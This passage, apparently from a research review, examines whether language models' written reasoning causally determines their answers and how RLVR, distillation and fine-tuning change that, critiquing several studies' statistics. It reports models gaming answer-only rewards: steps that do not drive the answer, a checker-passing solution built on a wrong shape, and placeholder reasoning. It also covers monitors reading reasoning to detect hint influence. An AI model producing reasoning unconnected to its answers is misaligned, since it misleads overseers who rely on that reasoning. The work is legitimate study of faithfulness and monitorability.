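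Pan and Pan edited the problem rather than the model's reasoning. They replaced one line of the problem with a given value and had the model solve the new version from the beginning, so a proper response is simply a correct answer to the edited problem. A model that solves one problem is expected to be more likely to solve a very similar one, so the 7.4-point gap is weak evidence of how large the gap would be in a test that edits the reasoning.

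Xin edited the model's own reasoning and reported a separate score for problems where the steps before the edit were correct. Angdembay and colleagues used human judgments of whether 1,303 reasoning texts were faithful. People judged 45% of the texts with wrong answers to be unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with correct answers.

| Data | All cases | Correct cases only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
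| GLM-5.3, edited problems (Pan and Pan) | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B, edited reasoning (Xin) | 17.8% | 43.5% | 25.7 points |
| Human judgments of faithfulness (Angdembay and colleagues) | 73.9% | 86.4% | 12.5 points |

For Qwen3-14B, which almost never made a mistake, Xin's two scores were the same. However, 69% of the texts that people judged unfaithful had wrong answers, so a study of unfaithful reasoning that kept only correct answers would discard most of them. These judgments may partly reflect the wrong answers, since a text that ends in an error may look less faithful.

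To see how much of GLM-5.3's gap was related to difficulty, Pan and Pan grouped the problems by the number of operations that an experimenter could edit. With D now standing for that number, the covariance splits into two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(A,C) = \text{Cov}\big(E[A \mid D],\,E[C \mid D]\big) + E\big[\text{Cov}(A,C \mid D)\big]$$

Variation between groups made up 42.8% of the gap, or about 3.1 of the 7.4 points. The rest lay within groups. This split depends on how difficulty is measured. Grouping the same problems by how far the edit moved the right answer lowered the between-group share to 26.6%. The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because GLM-5.3's success rate did not fall steadily as operations increased. It responded properly to 92% of edits on problems with one operation, 38% with three and 55% with eleven. The 42.8% is therefore an association, not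 an estimate of how much of the gap difficulty caused.

The unexplained part is not evidence of shortcuts. Pan and Pan put a suggested answer in the problems, which was right about 70% of the time. Their detector found no use of the suggestions in the main runs, but it would have missed a model that silently copied a correct one. When they told models to rely on the suggested value in a separate test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied a wrong value in all 12 cases. A filter for correct answers would remove all 12 but keep any case in which a model copied a correct value.

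### What to report

Pan and Pan reviewed 18 papers and found that they varied in which answers they counted, though one study of faithfulness calls filtering for correct answers standard practice. The review points to two papers that limited an analysis to correct answers. Arcuschin and colleagues did this when looking for shortcuts on problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, and Bogdan and colleagues did it when measuring the importance of steps on MMLU. Both papers used other samples in other analyses. Other papers kept questions where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, or where a hint changed the answer, and several used every response. Pan and Pan chose the papers to compare methods, so the review doesn't show how common each choice is.

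One reasonable argument for the filter is that if the original reasoning was wrong, it may be unclear what the answer should be after an edit, and a change could be a coincidence. This is less of a problem on tasks where a rule gives the right consequence of every edit, and Pan and Pan recommend scoring all the answers there. On other tasks, they advise evaluators to state that the score applies only to correct answers, and to also report the score for all answers when they can estimate it.

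Reweighting the correct answers to match the difficulty of the full set is a poor substitute, since it removed only 23% to 34% of GLM-5.3's gap. The size of the filter's bias depends on the share of wrong answers, and Jia and Mu discarded about 14% of the questions on GSM8K and 42% on BBH. This weakens their argument that comparisons between tasks are safe because the filter biases every level of difficulty in the same direction. The direction is also uncertain. The discarded questions were presumably harder, which would make the true effect of difficulty larger than the measured one, but lucky guesses among the remaining questions would make it smaller.

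The table of four counts, as published for GLM-5.3, is the most useful thing to report because readers can calculate either score from it. Evaluators should also report the model's accuracy without reasoning, the rates for each type of edit, and how they treated unreadable responses. Pan and Pan counted GLM-5.3's 72 unreadable responses as failures to respond properly. Leaving them out would have lowered the gap from 7.4 to 7.1 points.

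## How training changes the structure found by intervention tests

Training usually makes a model more accurate, so the same problems become easier for it, and this alone can change the result of a causal test. Fu and colleagues offer the best evidence that RLVR moves reasoning toward the ideal chain, though the same caution applies to their results. They compared published models trained in different ways, then trained a small model themselves and tested it at several points during training.

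### Ordinary and reasoning models

Fu and colleagues tested five ordinary models and five reasoning models on six tasks each, giving 30 model-task pairs per group. The ordinary models showed a causal chain in 30% of pairs and the reasoning models in 63%.

Among the reasoning models, the result varied with the training method. QwQ-32B, trained almost entirely with RLVR, and DeepSeek-R1, trained with a mixture of RLVR and distillation, each showed a chain on five of six tasks. Three smaller models distilled from R1 showed a chain on three of the six tasks, as did Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model from Alibaba.

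It helps to count the arrows separately. As before, an effect of either the thinking text or the explicit steps counts as an arrow from the reasoning.

| Models | Pairs | Causal chain | Arrow from reasoning | Arrow from instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | 9 (30%) | 16 (53%) | 13 (43%) |
| Distilled from R1 | 18 | 9 (50%) | 17 (94%) | 9 (50%) |
| QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 10 (83%) | 11 (92%) | 1 (8%) |

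In nearly all the reasoning models, the answer depended on the reasoning, whether or not training included RLVR. A wrong hint in the prompt rarely affected the answers of QwQ-32B and R1, unlike those of the distilled models (last column).

Ordinary and reasoning models differ partly because most of the ordinary models are older. Four of the five are 2023 models that Bao and colleagues had already tested, and they showed a chain in only 6 of 24 pairs. The fifth, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, is newer. It had an arrow from the reasoning on all six tasks and an arrow from the instruction on three, about the same as the distilled models. The reasoning models also had two chances to show an arrow from the reasoning, because they have two kinds of reasoning text.

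The fairest comparison among the published models is between QwQ-32B, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, because all three started from the same base model. QwQ-32B showed five chains, and the other two showed three each. Since QwQ-32B and the distilled model both write thinking text but differ in their number of chains, Fu and colleagues conclude that the training method matters much more than the presence of thinking text.

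A difference of two tasks is weak evidence for this, though. Suppose two models are each tested on six tasks and show a chain in eight of the twelve tests. If both models are equally likely to show a chain, their totals will differ by at least two 55% of the time. The developers also used different data and amounts of training, so the method isn't the only thing that varied.

### Worked examples, fine-tuning and distillation

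Fu and colleagues also looked at several other methods. The effects below are R-ATEs, or net shares of right answers lost.

Fu and colleagues conclude that worked examples in the prompt slightly improve the causal structure. Without examples, GPT-3.5's reasoning had an average effect of 40.3% on its answers, and a wrong hint had an average effect of 16.2%. With two examples, the effect of the reasoning rose to 50.0% and the effect of the hint fell to 9.2%. The number of causal chains rose from two to three with two examples, fell back to two with four examples, and was three with eight.

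The weaker effect of misleading hints on GPT-3.5 when it is given examples comes entirely from addition, where the effect fell from 70.8% without examples to 17.6% with two and to zero with four or eight. On the other five tasks, the average effect rose from 5.3% without examples to 7.5% with two and 11.9% with eight. The largest increase was on the ProofWriter logic problems, from 3.3% to 32.9%.

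**Supervised fine-tuning and DPO.** For these methods, Fu and colleagues used three versions of Mistral-7B and gave each of them four worked examples.

| Version | Average accuracy | Chains | Effect of reasoning | Effect of a wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 31% | 3 | 39.9% | 36.9% |
| SFT | 30% | 0 | 32.4% | 39.4% |
| DPO | 28% | 1 | 30.1% | 19.7% |

They conclude that SFT makes answers depend more on irrelevant parts of the prompt, and that DPO reverses this but also weakens the link from reasoning to answer. The accuracies are too low to support either conclusion. The base model's 100% effect on addition comes from a single solved problem. When addition is excluded, a hint has almost the same effect on the base model (24.3%) and the DPO model (23.7%).

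Multiplication is hardly better. Bao and colleagues report that the DPO version solved 5 of 500 multiplications without the hint and 2 with it, which counts as a 60% effect. If we leave out multiplication too, the average effect of a hint falls at each stage, from 28.6% to 19.7% to 14.6%, so SFT now seems to help. On ProofWriter, where guessing would give 33%, the SFT and DPO versions scored 38% and 31%. It's hard to learn much about how a model uses its reasoning from a task it can barely do.

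**Distillation.** The distilled 32-billion-parameter model was more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (84% compared with 76%), but each model showed a chain on three tasks. Both had one on FOLIO. The distilled model's other two were on addition and MATH500 (a set of competition math problems), while the ordinary model's were on multiplication and ProofWriter. Fu and colleagues conclude that distillation improves performance without improving the causal structure. However, a wrong hint had a smaller average effect on the distilled model (2.5% compared with 5.3%). On addition, the effect was 2.2% compared with 19.7%.

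### Training one small model with GRPO

Isolating the effect of RLVR requires comparing the same model before and after that training. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, for 2,000 steps with GRPO on the DeepScaleR math problems. On the six test tasks, average accuracy rose from 59% to 62%, and the number of chains rose from one to four.

| Task | Effect of reasoning | Effect of a wrong hint | Type |
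|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit addition | 69.3% → 93.8% | 7.2% → 20.4% | III → III |
| Two-digit multiplication | 72.3% → 72.4% | 6.3% → 9.0% | III → III |
| MATH500 | 90.2% → 72.9% | 13.1% → 0% | III → I |
| ProofWriter | 49.9% → 39.2% | 11.2% → 1.5% | III → I |
| FOLIO | 58.1% → 46.0% | 3.8% → 0% | I → I |
| LogiQA | 27.3% → 27.7% | 3.1% → 1.9% | III → I |
| **Average** | **61.2% → 58.7%** | **7.5% → 5.5%** | **1 → 4 chains** |

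After RLVR training on math alone, the model had a causal chain on all three logic tasks. It can't have learned this by memorizing answers to the training problems. Fu and colleagues take it as evidence that RLVR teaches causal patterns that transfer to other subjects.

Resistance to hints transferred to other tasks. Before GRPO, the model already had an arrow from the reasoning to the answer on every task, so all three new chains appeared because an arrow from the instruction to the answer disappeared. The average effect of the reasoning on the answer fell slightly, with drops of 11 to 17 points on MATH500, ProofWriter and FOLIO. The trained model may be better at repairing corrupted steps, or it may depend less on what it wrote, but neither would be a stronger link from reasoning to answer. Only addition shows a clear increase in that link.

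The hint also became more harmful on addition problems. When the user suggested a wrong total, the model lost 7% of its right answers before training and 20% afterward. Addition was already type III, so the larger effect didn't change the count of chains. LogiQA was newly counted as a chain when the effect of the hint fell from 3.1% to 1.9%. If the model solves about half of the 600 problems, it went from losing about nine answers to losing about six, which changed the count only because the effect crossed the significance threshold.

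The average effect of a hint fell by 2.0 points in this run, which is less than the 2.8-point difference between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the distilled model that Fu and colleagues describe as minimal. The models differ in size and starting point, so this doesn't show that distillation works better. But the claim that RLVR, but not distillation, improves the structure depends on counting chains, and the average effects don't support it.

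### How the structure changed during training

Fu and colleagues also ran GRPO on the base version of Qwen2.5-3B and tested both models along the way. They published the effects for each task, from which one can calculate the averages over all six:

| Starting model | GRPO steps | Chains | Effect of reasoning | Effect of a wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0 | 1 | 61% | 7% |
| Instruct | 200 | 2 | 53% | 8% |
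| Instruct | 1,000 | 3 | 63% | 13% |
| Instruct | 2,000 | 4 | 59% | 5% |
| Base | 0 | 0 | 41% | 56% |
| Base | 600 | 1 | 68% | 15% |
| Base | 1,000 | 0 | 63% | 11% |
| Base | 2,000 | 2 | 65% | 15% |

In the run from the instruct model, the number of chains rises steadily, but the average effects don't change in step with it. After 1,000 steps, the model had three chains, yet a wrong hint reduced its accuracy more on average than before training. Most of that reduction was on addition, where the hint now made the model lose 58% of its right answers.

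The run from the base model has the opposite pattern. The average effects changed a great deal, nearly all of it in the first 600 steps, while the count of chains went from zero to one, back to zero and then to two. On addition, the effect of the reasoning rose from 5% to 98%. This run is better evidence for RLVR than the one that ended with four chains, because here the link from reasoning to answer became much stronger.

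It's less clear that this requires RLVR. When the prompt suggests an answer, a base model may repeat it. Before training, the base model lost 95% of its right answers on addition when given a wrong hint. Almost any training that teaches a model to solve the problem it is given should reduce this effect. Alibaba's instruct version of the same base model started with an effect of 61% from its reasoning and 7% from a hint, compared with 65% and 15% for the base model after 2,000 steps of GRPO. Alibaba's instruction training therefore produced much the same change. This also casts doubt on the inference Fu and colleagues draw from Mistral-7B, that fine-tuning generally weakens the structure.

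Fu and colleagues report one run from each starting model, and the results for individual tasks vary a lot between tests. In the run from the instruct model, the effect of the reasoning on LogiQA was 27% at the start, zero after 200 steps, 35% after 1,000 and 28% at the end. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show how much of this is noise. Without repeated runs, I would put little weight on a difference of one or two chains between checkpoints.

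### Irrelevant numbers in the question

Fu and colleagues attribute the effect of RLVR to a shift from spurious features, which merely happen to correlate with the right answer in the training data, to genuine ones, which bear on it. To measure this shift, they had GPT-4.1-mini add one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to each MATH500 problem. For example, one problem defines f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2) and asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0). The altered version also says that a = 7 and b = −5, which doesn't change the answer of 14/3.

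They then calculated the relative fall in accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{altered}}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

If a model solves 60% of the original problems and 45% of the altered ones, its accuracy has fallen by a quarter, so the gap is 25%. On MATH500, the gap for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 39% before GRPO to about 17% after 2,000 steps. This is a large improvement, although MATH500 resembles the training problems.

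Fu and colleagues also used this test to compare GRPO with distillation more directly. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-3B on the same math problems, once by distillation and once with GRPO. The distilled model did better than the GRPO model on the original MATH500 problems but worse on the altered ones. They also compared a published 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 with a version of it given further RLVR training. The further training raised accuracy on both sets of problems and narrowed the gap between them, but a substantial gap remained. They suggest that further training can only partly undo the spurious correlations a model picks up through distillation.

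However, the test doesn't measure whether the answer depends on the reasoning, because the experimenter changes the question and the model writes new reasoning in response. Suppose a model works the irrelevant 7 into its calculation and takes its answer from that calculation. It fails the altered problem even though its answer comes from its reasoning, as in the ideal chain. Another model might ignore the 7, work out the answer internally, and write steps that don't affect it. That model would have no gap. A smaller gap is evidence that a model reasons better, but it is compatible with any of the four causal structures.

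For each checkpoint of the two GRPO runs, Fu and colleagues calculated how much the number of chains and the gap had changed since the start of the run. The two changes had a correlation of −0.68 (p = 0.065), which Fu and colleagues call strong but marginally significant. Checkpoints that had gained more chains tended to have smaller gaps.

The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. A correlation of −0.68 gives that p-value with eight data points, the number of checkpoints in the two runs. Two of these are the starting points, where both changes are zero by definition. If the correlation were the same without them, p would be about 0.14. The calculation also assumes that the data points are independent, but each checkpoint in a run continues training from the one before it. In the run from the instruct model, the number of chains rose by one at every test, so it would correlate with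 anything else that changed steadily during training.

Fu and colleagues also did not report causal types for the two models trained on the same data, so their only controlled comparison of RLVR with distillation is on the irrelevant-number test. They conclude that developers must trade accuracy for causal robustness, but the accuracy part of this claim is also uncertain. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than distillation did on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. At the largest size, this held for the best published RL-trained model, but a second one did not do as well, possibly because its training questions were too easy.

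### Evidence from other tests

Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison of causal types on newer models or with more training runs. Other researchers have used different tests to compare training methods, and they disagree. For instance, Yu and colleagues found that RLVR does not generally raise either CIR or SR.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, compared models distilled from R1 with models from the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families that they class as RL-trained. They added a misleading cue, such as a statement that a reliable expert suggests option B, to the end of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. The distilled models switched to the suggested option more often.

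This finding agrees with Fu and colleagues that RL-trained models are better, although a larger effect of altered reasoning counts in a model's favor in one paper and against it in the other. These standards are mostly compatible because the researchers inserted different things. Random digits replace the steps of a calculation, so they should affect a model that uses its steps. An expert's opinion is a hint placed in the reasoning, and a model that has already worked out the answer has good reason to ignore it. Both papers therefore found that RL-trained models are harder to sway with a suggestion.

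In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model to memorize a wrong answer to a question and then had it reason about that question. The distilled models gave the memorized answer more often, and more often wrote reasoning that led to it. The paper calls this post-hoc explanation. But the fine-tuning might have changed the reasoning, which then led to the answer, as in a causal chain. The experiment can't distinguish these two possibilities because it doesn't change the reasoning and the memory separately. In other runs that combined the two changes, some answers followed the cue and others matched the memorized answer, so both routes evidently exist.

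The comparison also has two of the problems discussed earlier. It includes only questions that each model originally answered correctly, and the distilled and RL-trained models mostly come from different families, so training method isn't the only difference between them.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) provide more controlled evidence in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They ran GRPO on Qwen3-4B and on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, using different kinds of training data. Their main measure is how well a second model, reading the reasoning, can tell when a hint has influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced cases that this monitor catches, multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72.

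| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types combined | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Math | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

As in the run from the Qwen2.5-3B base model, most of the improvement came early. This pattern looks somewhat stronger in the table than it was, because the first column uses the best checkpoint of the early phase and the second measures progress from that peak. The results also depended heavily on the kind of training data. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its score considerably on code and slightly even on science questions. Training on problems that were too hard also helped little. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average score of 0.39 after training on easy math problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones, probably because it seldom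 found a right answer to the hard ones to learn from. Fu and colleagues trained only on math, so their results may not hold for RLVR on other data.

Xiong and colleagues also found that checkpoints with higher scores attended more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering. When answering, these checkpoints tended to attend less to their reasoning. The researchers conclude that the gains did not come mainly from a stronger causal link between reasoning and answer.

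They acknowledge that attention is only a rough guide to causal influence, and another of their results points the other way. When they replaced the conclusion at the end of the reasoning, higher-scoring Qwen3-4B checkpoints were more likely to change their answers to match. But models often copy the last line they see, as Garcia found with small models, which weakens this result as evidence of a causal link.

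The largest comparison that includes models from 2026 is by Basu and Chakraborty, who removed one sentence of reasoning at a time in 16 models. They report how often a removal changed the answer:

| Model | Their description | Sentiment of reviews | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | RL-trained | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| R1, 32 billion parameters | RL-trained | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| R1, 70 billion parameters | RL-trained | 35.6% | 92.5% |
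| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General-purpose | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | Thinking text without RL | 1.4% | 15.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that RL-based training for reasoning makes individual steps matter. The difference is large, but their labels for the models don't support this explanation. The two R1 models appear to be distilled versions, in which case their results show that steps can matter a great deal after distillation. Basu and Chakraborty note that Grok-4's developer has not said whether it used RL, and that they inferred the label from the model's behavior in tests, so Grok-4 can't serve as evidence that models without RL behave that way. They also list GPT-OSS-120B as general-purpose, although it belongs to OpenAI's family of open reasoning models. Removing a sentence changed its answers in only 0.3% of cases on sentiment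 and 10.9% on GSM8K.

The figures for o4-mini have a separate problem. When the researchers showed it a single sentence of its reasoning about a review, it gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time, although guessing between the two possible answers, positive and negative, would match about half the time. Either o4-mini nearly always reversed its judgment, or it often gave no answer that the software could read. If unreadable answers counted as changed answers, the 88.3% may be weak evidence of how much o4-mini relies on its steps.

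## Why reinforcement learning on correct answers can leave reasoning unused

Fu and colleagues found that RLVR can bring a model closer to the ideal causal chain. There is also a simple argument for why it might not:

1. The reward depends only on the final answer.
2. Models can learn some tasks without using the steps they write.
3. On those tasks, a model earns the same reward whether or not its answer depends on the steps.

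If this is true, accuracy can rise during training while the written reasoning has no effect on the answer. The most direct evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who measured CIR and SR before and after RLVR. CIR is low when cutting the reasoning short hardly changes the answer's probability. SR is low when a second model needs the question as well as the reasoning to reach the answer.

### How the reward affects the reasoning

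Standard RLVR rewards only the answer, apart from a small reward for format. Also rewarding the reasoning steps would not necessarily help. For RFEval, Han and colleagues planted wrong arguments in the reasoning of 12 models. They used a publicly available reward for reasoning steps to score outputs from four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Outputs that switched position without giving a reason scored slightly higher on average (0.67) than consistent ones (0.63).

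However, a reward for the answer can still shape the reasoning. When an attempt succeeds, GRPO makes its reasoning more likely along with its answer. In a simplified model where training can adjust the score of each possible text separately, the expected push toward a text x is

$$\text{push}(x) \propto \pi(x)\,\big(r(x) - \bar r\big)$$

Here π(x) is the probability that the model writes x, r(x) is the probability that it then answers correctly, and r̄ is the average of r(x) over all the texts it might write. Suppose the model writes a worked solution half the time and a vague plan the other half.

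| Situation | Correct after a worked solution | Correct after a vague plan | Push toward worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steps help | 90% | 50% | +0.10 |
| The answer does not depend on the steps | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| The model makes too many mistakes in the steps | 20% | 40% | −0.05 |

RLVR therefore favors worked solutions if the model is already good enough at the steps for them to improve its answers. If the steps make no difference to the answer, the reward favors neither the worked solution nor the vague plan, and if the model usually gets the steps wrong, training favors the vague plan. In a real model, the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training on the answers can also change the reasoning as a side effect.

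The argument shows only that RLVR can leave reasoning unused. How often that happens depends on the task and on what the model can do before training.

### Results on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 kinds of puzzles and problems with automatic checkers. They chose tasks where the model had some success but room to improve, and used 20,000 examples of each.

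| | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the score fell | 19 | 17 |
| Rank correlation between starting and final score | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Rank correlation between change in score and gain in accuracy | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.57 |

CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. The number of scores that fell is close to the 20 expected if RLVR were equally likely to raise or lower each score. This counts against the assumption that RLVR generally improves reasoning, but it isn't evidence that RLVR generally harms it.

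Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the other tasks. That percentage fits 17 out of 27, and if that is the count, SR did not fall on any task where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

The 50-point cutoff is approximate. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 0.11 to 0.56. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

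A model can score higher without reasoning validly. In one MATH problem, the model has to find the area of a region that is a square with diagonals of length 3. After training, it described the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5. Both shapes have an area of 4.5, so the checker would give this solution full reward.

The results for other models were mixed:

- **Qwen2.5-1.5B** ended with low CIR and SR on most tasks. Gains in accuracy went with gains in both CIR (a correlation of 0.59) and SR (0.45).
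- **Qwen2.5-7B** still had a CIR near zero on some tasks, but its SR generally improved. Neither score's correlation with accuracy was significant (0.22 for CIR and 0.17 for SR). The p-values imply that these correlations cover only about 28 tasks, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected.
- **Llama-3.2-3B** also showed low CIR and SR, so the problem is not confined to Qwen models.

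Yu and colleagues also tried DrGRPO, a variant of GRPO, on five tasks. The resulting texts were very similar to those from GRPO, and on two puzzles they were identical or nearly identical.

### Useful steps and vague plans

The texts help explain the scores. One geometry task was to find the orthocenter of a triangle, the point where its three altitudes meet. After training, the 3B model calculated slopes, wrote equations for the lines and solved for their intersection. Its answer depended on these steps, and a reader could check them.

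On a task that involves manipulating a matrix, the trained model listed the operations, such as removing the third column, replacing every 8 with a 6 and removing the second row, but never wrote down an intermediate matrix. Its accuracy still improved, so it had evidently learned to produce the result another way. One plausible explanation is that most entries in the answer are copies of numbers in the question, which the model can select as it writes the answer, whereas the coordinates of an orthocenter usually don't appear in the question.

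Yu and colleagues interpret a CIR near zero as a sign that the model settled on its answer before it began to reason. A model that solves a problem early and then checks its work can also have a low CIR, but this does not explain a low CIR when the text contains no solution. The low SR on such tasks supports their interpretation.

The most extreme example comes from Llama-3.2-3B on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle. By the end of training, its reasoning consisted of the words "reasoning process here", which it had copied from the prompt's description of the output format.

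The kind of task alone does not determine the result. The paper's appendix describes a model that began the orthocenter problem by explaining altitudes before training, but afterward wrote only that one should use the orthocenter formula. The appendix labels it the 3B model, but the main results show that CIR on this task rose for the 3B model, so the example probably comes from the 1.5B model. If so, the 3B model learned to carry out the calculation on the same task where the 1.5B model learned to omit it.

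### Training the model to answer directly

To find out whether the tasks required reasoning, Yu and colleagues trained the 3B model again with the same settings but had it answer immediately.

| Scores of the reasoning model after training | Average advantage of training with reasoning |
|---|---|
| CIR and SR both below 0.15 | −5.3 points |
| A high score on at least one of them | +18 points |

On the tasks with low CIR, the model did slightly better when it learned to answer without writing anything first. This is the strongest evidence that models can learn some tasks without using written steps. The low CIR also suggests that when the model did write steps, it did not take its answers from them. The two results are much more convincing together than either is alone.

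However, the comparison does not show that reasoning is useless for these tasks, because Yu and colleagues grouped them by how the model reasoned after training. A model that reasoned better might have gained more. On eight tasks with scores near zero, accuracy leveled off at about 0.3 under ordinary RLVR but reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 when the model first learned from enough of a stronger model's worked solutions. Under ordinary RLVR, the model learned to earn some reward without reasoning and kept doing so, even though reasoning could have earned more.

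This can happen because the simplified formula for the push compares rewards only among the texts that the model writes. If the model almost never writes a correct solution to a matrix problem, training has hardly any successful examples to reinforce.

### When the model cannot carry out the steps

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, provide a clearer example of how a model's starting ability matters. They gave Qwen2.5 models a graph of ten binary variables with probability tables, and asked for the distribution of one variable when another is set to a given value. These problems are relevant here because they require a calculation whose steps the model can write down, not because they are about causal graphs.

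Suppose v1 depends on v2 and v5, and the question sets v2 to 0. The table might then give a probability of 0.83 that v1 is 0 if v5 is 0, and 0.22 if v5 is 1. If v5 is 0 with probability 0.49, the answer is 0.83 × 0.49 + 0.22 × 0.51, or about 0.52. Adding up the cases like this is called marginalization. Harder questions require marginalizing over several variables, and the model can either handle them one or two at a time or write out one large sum.

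Lu and colleagues used GRPO with a reward based 80% on the answer and 20% on its format. They also trained models to give the answer directly, using supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers. The table shows accuracy on questions that set a variable, excluding those where setting it made no measurable difference to the result.

| Model | Relevant variables | Before RLVR | After RLVR | Trained to answer directly |
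|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 1 to 2 | 24.3% | 89.8% | 97.7% |
| 3B | 3 to 4 | 10.4% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 3B | 5 to 10 | 3.7% | 5.2% | 11.8% |
| 7B | 1 to 2 | 61.5% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 7B | 3 to 4 | 52.0% | 91.6% | 13.1% |
| 7B | 5 to 10 | 16.1% | 58.6% | 16.4% |

The 3B model ended up with much the same pattern of results as a model that had never learned to reason. It did well on the easiest questions, where it can often read the answer from a table in the prompt, and hardly improved on the rest. The 7B model improved greatly on the questions that require a longer calculation.

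Lu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the method used in 80 solutions from each model. On questions with 5 to 10 relevant variables, the share of the 3B model's solutions with no marginalization rose from 27.5% to 96.25%. For the 7B model, the share that handled variables one or two at a time rose from 40% to 97.5%. Across questions of all sizes, these shares ended at 80% for the 3B model and 32.5% for the 7B model. The 7B model's share is much lower across all sizes because easy questions need at most one sum. The classification seems reliable, since it agreed with the first author's judgment in 37 of 40 cases.

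The 3B model still wrote some text. In one example, it explained the question and then gave two numbers without calculating them. Its attempts to calculate had rarely succeeded before training, so guessing or copying from a table probably earned more reward on average. This corresponds to the negative push in the simplified example.

This study did not intervene on the reasoning, so it does not directly measure whether the 7B model's answers depended on its calculations, though the model's accuracy makes this likely. The direct-answer models had supervised training instead of RLVR, but that probably does not fully explain why they did worse. When Lu and colleagues used supervised training on the 7B model's own correct solutions, including the reasoning, the resulting model got 70.3% of the questions with 3 to 4 variables right, compared with 13.1% for the model that answered directly.

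### Other models and measures

Reasoning can still matter a great deal after RLVR. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that truncating the reasoning of RLVR-trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models made the final answer less likely, by 0.34 to 0.92 on average. Models trained with SFT had similar results. The test doesn't compare the same models before and after RLVR, so it doesn't show whether the training increased their dependence on reasoning.

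Han and colleagues did compare versions of the same models:

| Version | MiMo-7B, share faithful | Olmo-3-7B, share faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| SFT | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| RLVR only | 58.7% | Not tested |
| SFT, then RLVR | 46.3% | 50.9% |

One proposed explanation for why RLVR lowers faithfulness is that it rewards only format and correct answers. But RLVR alone barely changed MiMo-7B's faithfulness, which this explanation does not predict. The test also penalizes models for openly rejecting planted arguments. RLVR may have made the models better at this, so part of the fall in faithfulness scores could reflect an improvement.

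*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a contrasting result for the same family of models. It measures how much a model's explanations help to predict its behavior, and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model scored highest after its final round of RLVR. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model's explanations can become more informative about its behavior even if the model often rejects planted arguments.

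*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness generally fell during RL training for accuracy in models that process images as well as text. A language model judged faithfulness from the outputs, so this is evidence about whether the reasoning matches the answer, not about whether it caused the answer.

### Why the results differ from those of Fu and colleagues

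Fu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO, so the choice of model or algorithm can't explain their different conclusions.

Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from differences in what they tested. Fu and colleagues' new causal chains came from resistance to wrong hints, which Yu and colleagues did not test. A model could become harder to mislead without depending more on its reasoning, so both papers could be right. Neither found a consistent increase in the link from reasoning to answer when training started from this model.

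The strength of that link still differed between the two studies. After training, Fu and colleagues' model lost between 28% and 94% of its right answers on every task when its reasoning was corrupted. Yu and colleagues found a CIR below 0.1 on 18 of 40 tasks.

Fu and colleagues tested arithmetic, competition math and logic, whereas many of the tasks with low CIR involve manipulating matrices or solving puzzles. They also trained on varied math problems and then tested the model mostly on other kinds of tasks. Yu and colleagues trained and tested on the same narrow task, which gave the model thousands of chances to learn a shortcut for it. The large rise in CIR on MATH suggests that these differences matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how much each contributes, because MATH problems are both different in kind and more varied than those in a single ReasoningGym task.

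**Starting competence.** Fu and colleagues' model already depended on its reasoning for all six tasks before RLVR, so training had something useful to reinforce. Yu and colleagues found that tasks with a higher CIR before training tended to have a higher CIR afterward, although the correlation of 0.40 leaves most of the variation in final CIR unexplained. The contrast between Lu and colleagues' 3B and 7B models also suggests that starting competence matters. Model size is a poor substitute for measuring that competence. Basu and Chakraborty found that 37% of steps were necessary for a MiniMax model and none for Qwen3.5-122B, although both use 10 billion parameters per token.

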